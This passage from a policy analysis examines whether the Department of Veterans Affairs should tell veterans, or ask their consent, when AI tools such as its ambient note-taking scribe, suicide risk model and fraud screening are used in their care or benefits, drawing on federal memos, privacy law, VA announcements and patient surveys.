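The steps toward that goal are mostly administrative. The VA planned to bring all its high-impact uses up to the new standards, strengthen oversight in the regional networks and keep the public inventory up to date. None of the steps involves telling patients or claimants when AI is used in their own cases. In the same strategy, the VA foresees AI assistants that handle most benefit and health care transactions, and software that recommends treatments and makes preliminary decisions on claims. If that happens, veterans will encounter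 AI far more often, but their main source of information about it will still be an inventory they have to look up.

The VA also cited its research with veterans. On one visit its researchers spoke to 75 veterans, and 71% had no fears about the Ambient AI Scribe. The rest, about 22 people, had concerns, mainly about privacy. The sample is small and may not be representative. The finding also has little bearing on whether veterans should be told about the tool, because a person can be comfortable with it and still want to be told. Tim King, the Army veteran who spoke to Military Times, told Oliverio that he would need to know what AI "really does" before accepting it.

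M-25-21 required a new compliance plan within 180 days. FedScoop compared agencies' 2024 and 2025 plans and noted that the VA described its trouble getting access to authoritative data in nearly the same terms in both. The problem matters for notice because the VA can't reliably tell a veteran which tools it used on a case unless its systems record their use.

### Consent, recording and privacy law

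Federal law requires the VA, as far as practicable, to treat patients only with their full and informed consent. VA regulations and VHA Directive 1004.01 require the clinician to explain the proposed treatment, its expected benefits and foreseeable risks, the reasonable alternatives, and what is likely to happen without the treatment. Patients can refuse or change their minds.

These rules cover treatments and procedures, so they are hard to apply to AI. Software that drafts a note is neither. A program that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy is part of a procedure, but the patient has normally already consented to the colonoscopy. The doctor would probably need to mention the program if it changed the risks or replaced an alternative that the patient might prefer. If it only helped the doctor spot growths, the case for separate consent would be weaker.

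VHA Directive 1078, which covers photographs and recordings of patients, is more relevant to a tool that listens to an appointment. It generally requires consent, although the form of consent depends on the purpose of the recording. Because the directive concerns recording, it matters equally whether AI or a human typist works from the tape. It doesn't help a patient whose doctor types a summary into a chat tool after the appointment, because nobody has recorded anything.

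The Privacy Act of 1974 covers personal information that federal agencies keep in their records. When the VA asks a veteran for such information, it must explain its legal authority, the main purpose, the usual ways it may share the information, and the consequences of not providing it. This explanation does not include what software will later process the information. The act also lets people see their records and ask for corrections, so a veteran who finds a mistake in an AI-drafted note can ask the VA to correct it, even if no one told them AI was used.

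One part of the Privacy Act is more like the notice that M-24-10 required. Federal agencies sometimes compare their databases to find people who may no longer qualify for a benefit. Before an agency cuts payments because of a match, it must generally verify the information, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding. These protections, which Congress added in 1988, apply whether or not the matching software uses AI, but they cover only certain record comparisons, not most of the VA's AI tools.

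State disclosure laws probably do not apply to VA hospitals, because under long-standing constitutional doctrine states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without clear permission from Congress. The private clinics that treat some veterans at the VA's expense remain subject to many state rules. California, for example, requires many health care providers to label clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A veteran in California could therefore get a notice about AI from a private clinic but not from the VA hospital that sent her there.

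### The case for and against the 2025 change

Vought justifies M-25-21 by arguing that excessive procedure keeps useful technology from the public. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements," to match safeguards to the risk, and to let officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level. In an email that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released, Worthington welcomed the "clear direction" of a new memo, apparently M-25-21, and promised to help staff meet its "streamlined requirements." A VA AI leader told VA OIG that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level."

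If every new tool had to wait for a lengthy review, clinicians would lose time they could spend with patients. The VA estimates that VA GPT saves each user about ten hours a month, for $1.25. That estimate comes from users' own feedback and may be too high, but even a fraction of those hours would justify the expense.

This is a good argument for simpler reviews, but a weaker one for dropping the notice requirement. A sentence from a nurse or a line in a letter takes much less work than the testing and impact assessments that M-25-21 keeps. Notice about adverse decisions would take more, because lawyers might have to agree on an explanation for each type of claim. Patients who hear about every minor tool may also stop paying attention. But OMB could have dealt with both problems by limiting notice to the uses that matter most. Vought gave no specific reason for removing the requirement.

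Critics have mostly objected to the weakening of safeguards in general. The Federation of American Scientists warned that agencies now have to build more of their own safeguards, and that those with less money and expertise may protect people less well. The same could happen among the VA's hospitals, which differ in staff and resources. Saubestre, quoted in the Military.com article *AI at the VA*, argued that veterans' health data needs "stronger protections–not fewer."

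Jon Retzer of Disabled American Veterans argued for notice when he told Oliverio that human oversight alone does not settle whether veterans are informed. M-25-21 is weak on this point because most of its safeguards operate inside the agency. A reviewer may approve an AI scribe that is accurate on average, but only people who were at an appointment can tell that it left out a symptom. Patients are more likely to check a note if they know software drafted it.

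In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits VA medical facilities, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that includes patient privacy and transparency among seven elements of responsible AI use, according to VA OIG. The guidance does not have the force of a federal rule.

Nobody has shown that veterans heard less about AI after April 2025. The earlier notice requirement may not have lasted long enough to change what staff did, and the VA could have kept giving notices after it ended. But ending the requirement did make it easier to stop giving notice, because a hospital that stops telling patients about a deployed tool no longer breaks an OMB rule.

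Congress could restore the duty by law. In 2023 Senators Gary Peters, Mike Braun and James Lankford introduced the Transparent Automated Governance Act. It would have required federal agencies to notify people who were interacting with certain AI or other automated systems, or who were subject to critical decisions made with them, and to offer appeals with human review. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Any similar bill now pending will also lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The words "other automated systems" would be worth keeping in a new version, because they could cover the rule-based software that decides some survivors' claims. Both OMB memos left that software out.

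## Deciding which uses veterans should be told about

Because no federal rule requires individual notice for most uses of AI, the VA largely decides which ones to mention. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Matt Rosendale, then a Republican congressman from Montana, wanted the department to get patients' consent before using AI in diagnosis or treatment. U.S. Medicine, a publication for federal health professionals, reported that he got VA leaders to agree at a hearing that they have a responsibility to notify veterans if such technology will play a part in their care. That agreement leaves open which uses count. It clearly covers a program that reads a scan but may not cover one that books the appointment.

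### Four places to draw the line

The VA could tell veterans about every use of AI, only about uses that affect their care or money, or only about AI that talks to them or records them. It could also tell them nothing directly and rely on public documents.

If staff tell veterans about every use of AI, no official has to decide for veterans what is worth knowing, and no tool goes unmentioned because someone labeled it low-risk. Some places already require this in health care. Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. CPSA, the medical regulator in the Canadian province of Alberta, requires physicians to tell patients when they use AI, even for taking notes (*When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients*, 2026).

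The main drawback of explaining AI tools to patients is the time it takes. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a routine of 60 to 90 seconds: one sentence saying that AI will assist, a half-minute summary of its purpose and limits, and a quick check that the patient has understood. A doctor who explained one tool to each of 16 patients a day would spend 16 to 24 minutes on it, and many visits involve more than one tool. The VA could save that time by listing the tools in the registration paperwork, but few people would read the list. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes patients having to sign forms to get care at a clinic, even though the forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them.

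A rule limited to care and money would reserve notices for cases in which a mistake could harm the veteran, who may also be the person best placed to notice it. But it would be hard to decide which uses qualify. A chat tool that summarizes a patient's history doesn't choose the treatment, for example, but the doctor may rely on its summary when choosing one. A narrow reading of the rule would exclude the chat tool, while a broad one would cover most clinical software.

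It is much easier to tell whether a machine is talking to or recording someone. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when patients interact directly with an AI system. UC San Diego Health goes a little further and labels messages drafted by AI even when a doctor has edited them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. Members of its AI committee had debated whether the label was necessary, since doctors use other shortcuts and the mention of AI might worry patients. But a rule about conversations and recordings would not cover software that reads scans, calculates risk scores or handles claims, which can affect a veteran's life far more than a chatbot that gives directions to the clinic.

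Public documents don't take time from appointments or alarm anyone. But veterans have to look for them, and the inventory doesn't cover individual cases. These documents work better as a supplement to individual notice than as a replacement for it.

### What patients say they want

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). 81% wanted to know about AI that analyzes scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% about AI that takes notes, and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure.

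The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports the results of another national survey, conducted in November 2025, which asked people to choose between being asked for permission, only being notified, and neither.

| Use of AI | Ask permission each time | Notify each time, no permission needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments or diagnosing | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Taking notes or writing visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
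| Billing or scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

Respondents wanted to give permission for billing software almost as often as for a tool that listens to their appointment. Many were probably reacting to the word "AI" rather than to the task, though some may have strong views about billing. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to ask for more information, since the published questions did not make them choose between an explanation of the software and another minute with the doctor. These surveys are therefore good evidence against telling patients nothing, but they don't help the VA much in choosing between the other options.

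People may also want to know about AI without wanting to refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at a large hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement averaged 4.48 for informing all patients about AI but 3.33 for letting patients opt out. The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white, and its members had volunteered to advise hospitals, so they may not be typical patients.

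None of these surveys was of VA patients, who are older than the general population and mostly men. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports how views differ by age and sex. In its 2023 survey of 2,021 US adults, 63% said it was "very true" that notice was important to them, and 5% said it was not at all true. On a 4-point scale, people aged 60 or over averaged 3.57 and those under 30 averaged 3.14. Men averaged slightly lower than women, 3.32 against 3.45. If veterans resemble other people of their age and sex, they probably want notice at least as much as the public does.

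There is less direct evidence from veterans. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 250 veterans with cancer at the Overton Brooks VA Medical Center in Louisiana answered a questionnaire about AI's usefulness, staff competence, safety concerns and oversight. Of these, 48% agreed to AI in their own care, and 95% wanted it rigorously tested and used with a physician involved. But a patient who wants a doctor to supervise AI may not want to hear about it at every visit.

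### Whether notice lowers trust

Experiments suggest that mentioning AI makes people think less of a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The advertisements, assigned at random, either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when it was used for administration, and about 3.15 when it was used for diagnosis or treatment. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, even when they used it only for administration. The differences were fairly small.

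*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with 1,030 adults and more questions. People who read that a doctor used AI were less inclined to follow that doctor's treatment plan and more inclined to seek a second opinion. The effect was mostly stronger among participants under 45, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and advise caution about it. If the age difference is real, it would be reassuring for the VA, whose patients are older.

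Neither experiment involved VA patients, and both probably overstate what the VA would lose by telling veterans about its use of AI. An advertisement for an unfamiliar doctor contains so few facts that any mention of AI stands out, while a veteran who has seen the same doctor for years knows much more about that doctor. In the 2026 experiment, the comparison group also read that the doctor *never* used AI. That promise may itself attract some people and account for part of the gap. Neither experiment tested what happens to trust when patients discover AI that nobody mentioned, which the VA would also need to know.

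Even if notice does lower trust, that alone doesn't justify withholding it. Under the legal doctrine of informed consent, doctors must disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. People who choose a different doctor because of AI evidently think it matters to that decision. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues cite evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases (*Inside AI malpractice law*, 2025).

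Telling patients only "we use AI" can also mislead them, because they still won't know whether their care will be better or worse. If a nurse explains what the tool does and who checks its work, the patient has something to judge.

### Disabled American Veterans and the comparison with other tools

The most common objection to telling patients about AI is that clinicians don't announce the other tools they use. Mello and her colleagues acknowledge that doctors rarely discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or online medical references with patients, although both affect treatment. A bioinformatician in the focus group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons need permission for each type of suture, or must admit to looking something up in the middle of the night. A patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of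 AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools is not the customer's concern. Another patient in that study wanted to be told, so that he would know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, denies that clinicians have a duty to tell patients when they use these systems. He rejects the arguments for it from risk, patients' rights, autonomy and the importance of the information to patients. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by helping people who use a system badly avoid accountability. A hospital might argue, for example, that the patient knew about the AI and went ahead. The VA could reduce this danger by stating in its notices that its staff remain responsible for the result.

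Stein and colleagues reply that AI differs from older tools because its reasoning is harder to explain, the proof of its benefits is patchy, and it tends to prompt an action, often when the clinician hasn't asked for anything. These differences are real, but they don't apply to all AI, and some apply to other tools too. A VA doctor who opens VA GPT has chosen to consult it, while an automatic electrocardiogram reader gives an opinion nobody requested. The comparison with other tools is a good reason not to announce software merely because it contains AI, but a weaker reason to say nothing about a tool whose errors the patient could catch.

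Disabled American Veterans (DAV), which has nearly a million members, wants veterans to be told when AI is used in decisions about their care or benefits. Retzer (2025), a DAV legislative director, urged the Veterans Benefits Administration in Senate testimony to make full use of AI in processing claims, provided that it trains its staff and controls quality. But he told Military Times that AI must not weaken veterans' due process, make it harder for them to get benefits they have earned, or replace human judgment where a decision calls for it.

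Retzer also rejects the idea that veterans need no notice as long as a human makes the final decision. He is right, because unlike a suture, which doesn't affect what the surgeon knows about the patient, software often selects or writes the material that the person deciding works from. If a claims tool overlooks a document, the processor may never open it, but a veteran who knew about the tool could point the document out.

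Like OMB's high-impact category, though, Retzer's rule leaves officials to judge how much AI has to contribute to a decision before it counts.

### Ask, tell or neither

Mello and two colleagues, Char and Xu, published a framework in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 for deciding when a hospital should ask patients about an AI tool, tell them about it, or do neither. The framework deals with tools that a human oversees, so it also assumes that human oversight does not settle the question of notice. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sets out its two tests:

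1. How great is the risk of physical harm? This depends on the risk the tool poses, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm could be.
2. Can the patient do anything useful with the information? The patient might opt out, or might change their behavior in a way that serves their interests.

The second test is needed because patients can't always do anything about a dangerous tool. Mello describes a hypothetical hospital program that scans records every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25%. The program fails to warn about one patient, who dies. The risk was serious, but it's hard to see what he could have done with a leaflet about the program while recovering from surgery. The hospital could have helped him more by checking how well the program worked on patients like him.

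If a hospital tells patients about an AI tool, Mello recommends that it cover six points: that it is using the tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and what choice the patient has. VA staff could explain most of this in a minute, but monitoring would be harder because the public inventory contains little about it.

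Mello and her colleagues think that telling patients about every AI tool is impractical and doesn't always benefit them, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. They still want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it.

Stein and colleagues would give patients somewhat more. They propose general written disclosure for low-risk AI, asking patients for a simple yes or no for medium-risk AI, and full informed consent for high-risk AI. They also call for full consent if refusing a medium-risk tool would put the patient at greater risk. They would disclose low-risk AI even if patients can't refuse it, because they think some people value knowing for its own sake. That is a reasonable argument for a poster or a web page, which costs little, but a weaker one for using appointment time.

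A right to refuse also has practical limits. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that staff can leave off from AI built into the systems a hospital runs on. It argues that patients have a strong claim to keep their data out of an avoidable tool, but a weaker claim to a separate, AI-free service with its own staff. VA staff should therefore offer a choice only where they can honor it.

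The VA would need to broaden the first test before using the tests for benefits. That test covers only physical harm, so a program that wrongly stopped a veteran's only income might count as low-risk. Retzer's phrase "care or benefits" covers such a program, and the VA could cover it too by adding serious financial harm to the first test.

### The tests applied to four VA uses

With that addition, the tests give four different answers.

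| Use | Harm from an error | What the veteran can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking scribe | A wrong record can affect later treatment and claims | Refuse it, or check the note | Ask first |
| Suicide risk score | Staff may miss someone in danger, or alarm someone who isn't | Talk to staff, correct facts, accept or decline help | Tell in person when staff act on the score |
| Payment fraud model | A stolen or delayed payment | Confirm or correct bank details | Publish its existence; tell the veteran if the VA holds a payment |
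| Staff meeting transcriber | Usually slight | Usually nothing | No individual notice |

The scribe is the easiest case because the doctor can write the note without it, so a patient can refuse it at no medical risk. Mello, Char and Xu provide a sample consent form for this kind of tool, while Stein and colleagues think a simple yes or no is enough. Either way, staff should ask the patient before switching it on.

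Deciding what to tell veterans about the suicide risk score is harder. Each month the VA's model flags the 0.1% of VHA patients with the highest estimated risk, about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that only about one in 2,000 flagged patients died by suicide, and that the model missed 98% of the deaths. An automatic letter to everyone flagged would therefore frighten many people, and it might wrongly reassure those who didn't receive one.

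The VA can tell flagged veterans about the model without sending a letter. The clinician who contacts them can explain that a computer model prompted the call, say what it can't predict, and ask how they are doing. Most participants in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* favored such models. Some feared that talking about risk could bring on suicidal thoughts, but a review of earlier research found that asking about suicide may reduce them.

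Asking veterans for permission would defeat the purpose of screening for payment fraud. The VA's model looks for suspicious changes to direct deposit details, and a thief who had taken over a veteran's account could refuse the screening. Describing the warning signs in detail would also help thieves avoid them. The VA can say publicly that it screens these changes, then contact the veteran promptly if it holds a payment, since the veteran can usually clear up a false alarm.

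The VA should give veterans more notice when its use of AI could put them under suspicion. It has planned to use AI to look for possible fraud in more than 15 years of Disability Benefits Questionnaires, the medical forms that support claims. DAV asked the department what would cause the tool to flag a form, what would happen next, and how and when veterans would learn that the VA had reviewed their records. Retzer told the Senate that there were fewer than 200 fraud convictions a year, against almost 3 million claims processed. He acknowledged that convictions miss some fraud, but false alarms could still easily outnumber real cases. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of 3 million honest claims, 30,000 veterans would come under suspicion.

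It would be sensible for an employee to check each flag first, and for the VA then to tell the veteran about any remaining concern, including the part AI played, in time to respond before a decision. Writing to all 30,000 immediately would alarm many people needlessly, and waiting until the VA had cut someone's benefits would be too late to prevent the harm. DAV has asked about notice whenever the VA reviews a veteran's records, which suggests that it might want veterans to be told earlier.

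The VA normally doesn't need to tell veterans about an AI tool that transcribes staff meetings, because they aren't in the room and could do nothing with the information. The employees it records should know about it. The answer for veterans changes if staff discuss a particular patient and someone pastes the AI summary into that patient's record, because the tool is then producing clinical documentation and the VA should apply the tests again.

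## Asking permission when AI takes notes at an appointment

Under the VA's stated policy, staff ask veterans for permission before using the Ambient AI Scribe. To follow it, someone has to explain the tool, ask permission and wait for an answer in the first minute or so of the appointment.

### From the question to the signed note

The Military.com article *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025) describes a typical visit. The provider asks permission, and if the veteran agrees, a device in the exam room records the conversation. Software processes the audio as people talk, picks out symptoms, diagnoses, medications and treatment plans, and drafts a note. The provider reviews and signs the draft before it goes into the veteran's record. The veteran can ask the provider to stop recording at any point.

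The software also has to identify who is speaking, because caregivers may join the conversation, according to VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System's *Transforming care through conversation VA’s Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026). If it confused the speakers, it could put a wife's back pain in her husband's record. The provider's review is an important safeguard against such mistakes.

A federal contracting notice called for tools that let providers start recording without typing in the patient's details and that can insert the draft note into the record automatically, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. This saves work, but a doctor who no longer copies and pastes the draft has one less occasion to read it.

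Military hospitals use similar tools. In the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026), Col. Matthew Royall, a physician, says that providers can pause the recording and add laboratory results to it later, and that they must review and sign the note. The signed note becomes a permanent part of a record that stays with service members when they move to the VA. New veterans may therefore have AI-drafted notes on file before anyone at the VA asks them about a scribe.

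It is harder to find out what happens to the audio. In September 2025, Tom Barrett, who chairs the House subcommittee on VA technology, asked whether the VA deletes a recording after transcribing it. Worthington, then the VA's chief AI officer, replied that the department had procedures for this but that he did not have the details in front of him, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Minneapolis VA Healthcare System introduces new AI technology*, a VA physician, Bayer, later told patients that the system automatically deletes the audio after 30 days. He did not say what happens to the transcript, or to a partial recording if a patient changes their mind halfway through.

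A patient who hears only that the VA doesn't share the recording might also not realize that a private company's software processes it. Military.com reported that recordings stay within VA systems and that the VA does not share them with third parties or allow their use to train commercial AI models. But Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that one software supplier, Abridge, processes veterans' health information in "dedicated commercial cloud environments." Both accounts can be true if the VA controls that part of the cloud and does not count its own contractor as a third party. Worthington told the subcommittee that VA contracts let suppliers use health information only for the agreed purpose.

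### What medical centers tell patients

VA medical centers have announced the scribe in press releases and on their websites, and some tell patients much more than others. Bayer promised patients in Minneapolis that their clinician would ask permission at each visit before turning on the scribe. Orlando VA Health Care System (2026) told veterans that staff would inform them "when the technology is being used" and that they could decline. That wording would allow a clinician to mention the scribe after it had started.

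The Montana VA wrote that veterans can "DECLINE" the tool, but did not mention that anyone would ask their permission. In Indiana, the VA told patients that they could opt out at any time without affecting their care or benefits. Ramey's *Ambient AI scribe now available at VASNHS* gave patients in southern Nevada the same message in almost identical words, and Charon's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence (AI) scribe assistance to roll out in Primary Care* used similar wording for Providence, Rhode Island. The three statements probably came from a shared template.

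| Announcement | Do staff ask first? | Can the patient refuse? | How long does the VA keep the audio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Yes, at each visit | Yes, at any time | 30 days |
| Southern Nevada, press release | Yes, for "verbal consent" | Yes | No information |
| Southern Nevada, web notice | No information | Yes, at any time | No information |
| Orlando | Staff "inform" patients | Yes, at any time | No information |
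| Montana | No information | Yes | No information |
| Providence | No information | Yes | No information |
| Indiana | No information | Yes, at any time | No information |

All seven announcements tell patients that they can refuse, but only two say that patients will be asked for permission first. The two announcements from southern Nevada differ on this point, although they cover the same clinics. The differences may therefore come from how communications staff describe the scribe, and clinicians may well ask every patient at a center whose announcement doesn't mention asking.

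None of the announcements names the company that supplies the software. Those from Orlando, Montana and Providence also don't mention that the scribe makes an audio recording, and instead use words such as "listening" and "documenting." Montana and Providence link to a VA video that may explain more, but a patient who reads only the page might think the scribe works more like dictation.

### Consent or opt-out?

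The procedure described by VA press secretary Slaven is, taken literally, an opt-out. The provider asks first but can go ahead without a yes, as long as the veteran "chooses not to opt out."

Other VA accounts suggest the department intends to get consent. Rep. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on Barrett's subcommittee, said at the hearing that the VA intended to use "an opt-in practice for consent" in the pilot, and Worthington did not correct her. The Minneapolis notice and the southern Nevada press release also describe consent, and the VA's directive on recording patients generally requires it. Slaven may have chosen his words loosely, but staff could follow his version in good faith and record people who never agreed.

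The choice between an opt-out and a consent rule matters for patients who give no clear answer and for those who have only read about the scribe. Under an opt-out, a hospital could argue that an email or a poster had given patients their chance to object. A consent rule would still require someone to ask patients for permission, though the email would help prepare them.

The choice between consent and an opt-out also affects whether anyone can check what staff did. If staff must get consent and write down each yes, an auditor can look for recordings without one. With an opt-out, the auditor would have to find refusals that staff ignored, and staff who ignore a refusal are unlikely to write it down. The VA could remove the doubt by instructing providers not to start the scribe until the veteran has said yes.

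### Four people's accounts

Markus Williams, the Navy veteran, told Military Times that a nurse had asked if he "was cool with them using AI" to help with notes. He declined, and said the nurse "didn't seem too happy."

Williams's account is good evidence that at least one clinic asks permission and that a patient there can refuse. But the question, as he recalled it, did not mention a recording, and he left without understanding the tool, although Slaven says providers explain how it works. Williams may have shortened what the nurse said. Her reaction, if he read it correctly, is a more serious problem, because a less confident patient might have given in.

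Nobody had asked Tim King, an Army veteran, for permission to use the AI scribe, and he said he would refuse if anyone did. GovCIO Media reported that roughly 4,000 VA staff were using the scribe in mid-2026. That was about 1% of the department's workforce, so most veterans would have had no reason to be asked. King's experience would be evidence of a failure only if VA records showed that one of his providers had used the scribe with him.

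Helen Cooper, a Marine Corps veteran and retired nurse from a VA medical center in Tennessee, would welcome the scribe. She said VA doctors repeatedly fail to write down veterans' concerns and overworked staff fill charts with "absolute nonsense." Charles Faulk, an Air Force veteran and former VA physician, estimated that the burden of writing notes had "probably tripled in the past quarter century." He thought AI might make clinicians' lives more livable.

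Cooper and Faulk have seen the problem firsthand, which gives their views weight. But neither described using the scribe, so their accounts are better evidence of the need for help with notes than of how well this tool provides it. Their argument also implies that refusing the scribe does not guarantee a better note, because a tired doctor may end up typing it from memory that evening. A fair request for consent would mention this as well as the privacy risks.

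### From ten pilot sites to a national contract

Before it used AI to take notes, the VA tested human scribes at 11 medical centers between 2020 and 2022, in cardiology, orthopedic and emergency departments, according to GAO's *VA Health Care* (2022). GAO found that the VA had followed four of five good practices for designing a pilot. Patients can see a human scribe taking notes in the room, but they may not notice software running on a phone or computer, especially during a video appointment.

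The VA began its search for an AI version with a competition it launched in 2023. Abridge was one of two winners, and a smaller company, Knowtex, was a finalist. In July 2024 the VA announced plans to give pilot contracts to Abridge and Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, but Knowtex later replaced Nuance. Fierce Healthcare reported that Abridge's pilot contract was worth $5.3 million. Carolyn Clancy, a senior VA health official, said shortly before the launch that there had been "a lot of sensitive policy issues in terms of informed consent."

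The VA launched the scribe in October 2025, starting with ten medical centers. Orlando announced it in January 2026, and Montana, southern Nevada and Providence followed in March. By September, Abridge alone was in use at more than 75 of the VA's 170 medical centers, according to Pennic. Its users included primary care clinics, a dozen specialties and the regional hubs that provide care by video.

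Robles reported on September 14 that the VA would expand the scribe gradually and was seeking a contract for the whole department. About a week later, Abridge announced that it had won a place on a contract worth up to $775.72 million over five years, or about $155 million a year. That figure is a ceiling shared among several suppliers, so the VA may spend much less.

Under this contract, individual medical centers and regional networks can place their own orders, so a veteran who uses two VA hospitals might encounter two different products, possibly with different rules for storing audio. Staff will need an explanation that fits the product they use, and a national script would have to allow for the differences.

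### What the pilots have shown so far

Evan Carey, then acting director of the VA's National AI Institute, told Barrett's subcommittee that the pilots would measure how well the tool performed, whether users accepted it, and how veterans felt about it and their care. When Budzinski asked about the target for reducing clinicians' workload, Carey offered to send the details later. The announcements from medical centers include no figures from VA clinics on time saved, errors in notes or how many patients refused.

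The southern Nevada press release includes some numbers, but they appear to come from health systems outside the VA. Clinicians there used a scribe in 55% of visits during an initial test, saved an average of two minutes of note-taking per appointment, and produced 17% more documentation. The longer notes may include symptoms that a hurried doctor would have left out, or they may only give the next doctor more to read.

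Other claims about time are much larger. Barrett said that scribes save providers two or three hours a week on average, while Military.com reported that the tool replaces 15 to 30 minutes of typing after each visit. A doctor who sees 16 patients a day and saves two minutes on each would save about two hours and 40 minutes a week, in line with Barrett's figure. Saving 15 to 30 minutes on each would save four to eight hours a day, which isn't plausible. A study of a Microsoft scribe by Providence (2026), a private health system in the western United States unrelated to the VA's Providence hospital, found only a modest reduction in the documentation burden.

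Military.com also reported that the VA had piloted the scribe with more than 800,000 veterans over six months. Six months doesn't fit an October launch, because the article appeared in mid-December. The 800,000 figure might be the number of patients enrolled at the pilot sites, or a target, so it isn't a reliable count of veterans who agreed to a recording.

Staff might rush the question because the scribe saves only two minutes per visit. The 60-to-90-second explanation that some researchers recommend for medical AI would take at least half of that time. Budzinski worried at the hearing that providers would have to act as ambassadors for the tool on top of their other work. The VA could ease the problem by sending veterans the explanation before the appointment, so the provider only has to answer questions and get a yes or no.

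### How answers change when patients know more

The most useful study of this conversation comes from NYU Langone Health in New York. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying out an AI scribe, and surveyed 103 patients who said they had been to appointments where a clinician used one.

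After reading a brief description of the AI scribe, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. After reading a longer version that covered the AI's features, data storage and the role of companies, only 57 (55.3%) agreed. More than a quarter of the group would therefore have accepted the scribe after a short explanation but not after a full one.

The size of that drop may not carry over to the VA. The patients' average age was 37, and more than 80% had a college degree. They were also answering a survey, so refusing had no consequences and could not disappoint a doctor. The longer text might also have put some people off by raising the subject of risk. Still, the direction of the result is believable, because the added details were the ones patients cared about. Nearly all of them said that how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could access it were important to their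 decision, and 59% did not want the supplier to have their data. Most of the VA announcements address these points only with a general assurance about security.

About 35% of the same patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health in front of a scribe, 41% about sexual health and 52% about illegal activity. This could matter a great deal at the VA, where doctors need candid answers about drinking, drugs and suicidal thoughts. A veteran may also worry about how a remark will look in a later disability claim, since claims processors read medical records. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept the scribe for routine visits and refuse it for sensitive ones.

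Clinicians also had difficulty asking permission. One doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Others didn't know where the company stored the data, so they couldn't have given a full explanation. Some relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the tool and didn't use it with them. That spares people an awkward question, but it also makes a clinic's refusal rate look lower than it would if staff asked everyone.

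Lawrence and colleagues recommend a two-step opt-in rule in which patients receive information before the visit and confirm their consent just before the recording. They would keep the question separate from general treatment forms. That advice would suit the VA well. King's "big email" could serve as the first step, as long as staff still ask in the room.

In a smaller survey, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, 36 of 54 respondents also wanted staff to ask for consent at every visit or every time they used the tool. Only six were content to agree once for all future visits. Fewer than half (26) said they would be likely to opt in. A recommendation from their own clinician would make 19 respondents more willing but six less willing.

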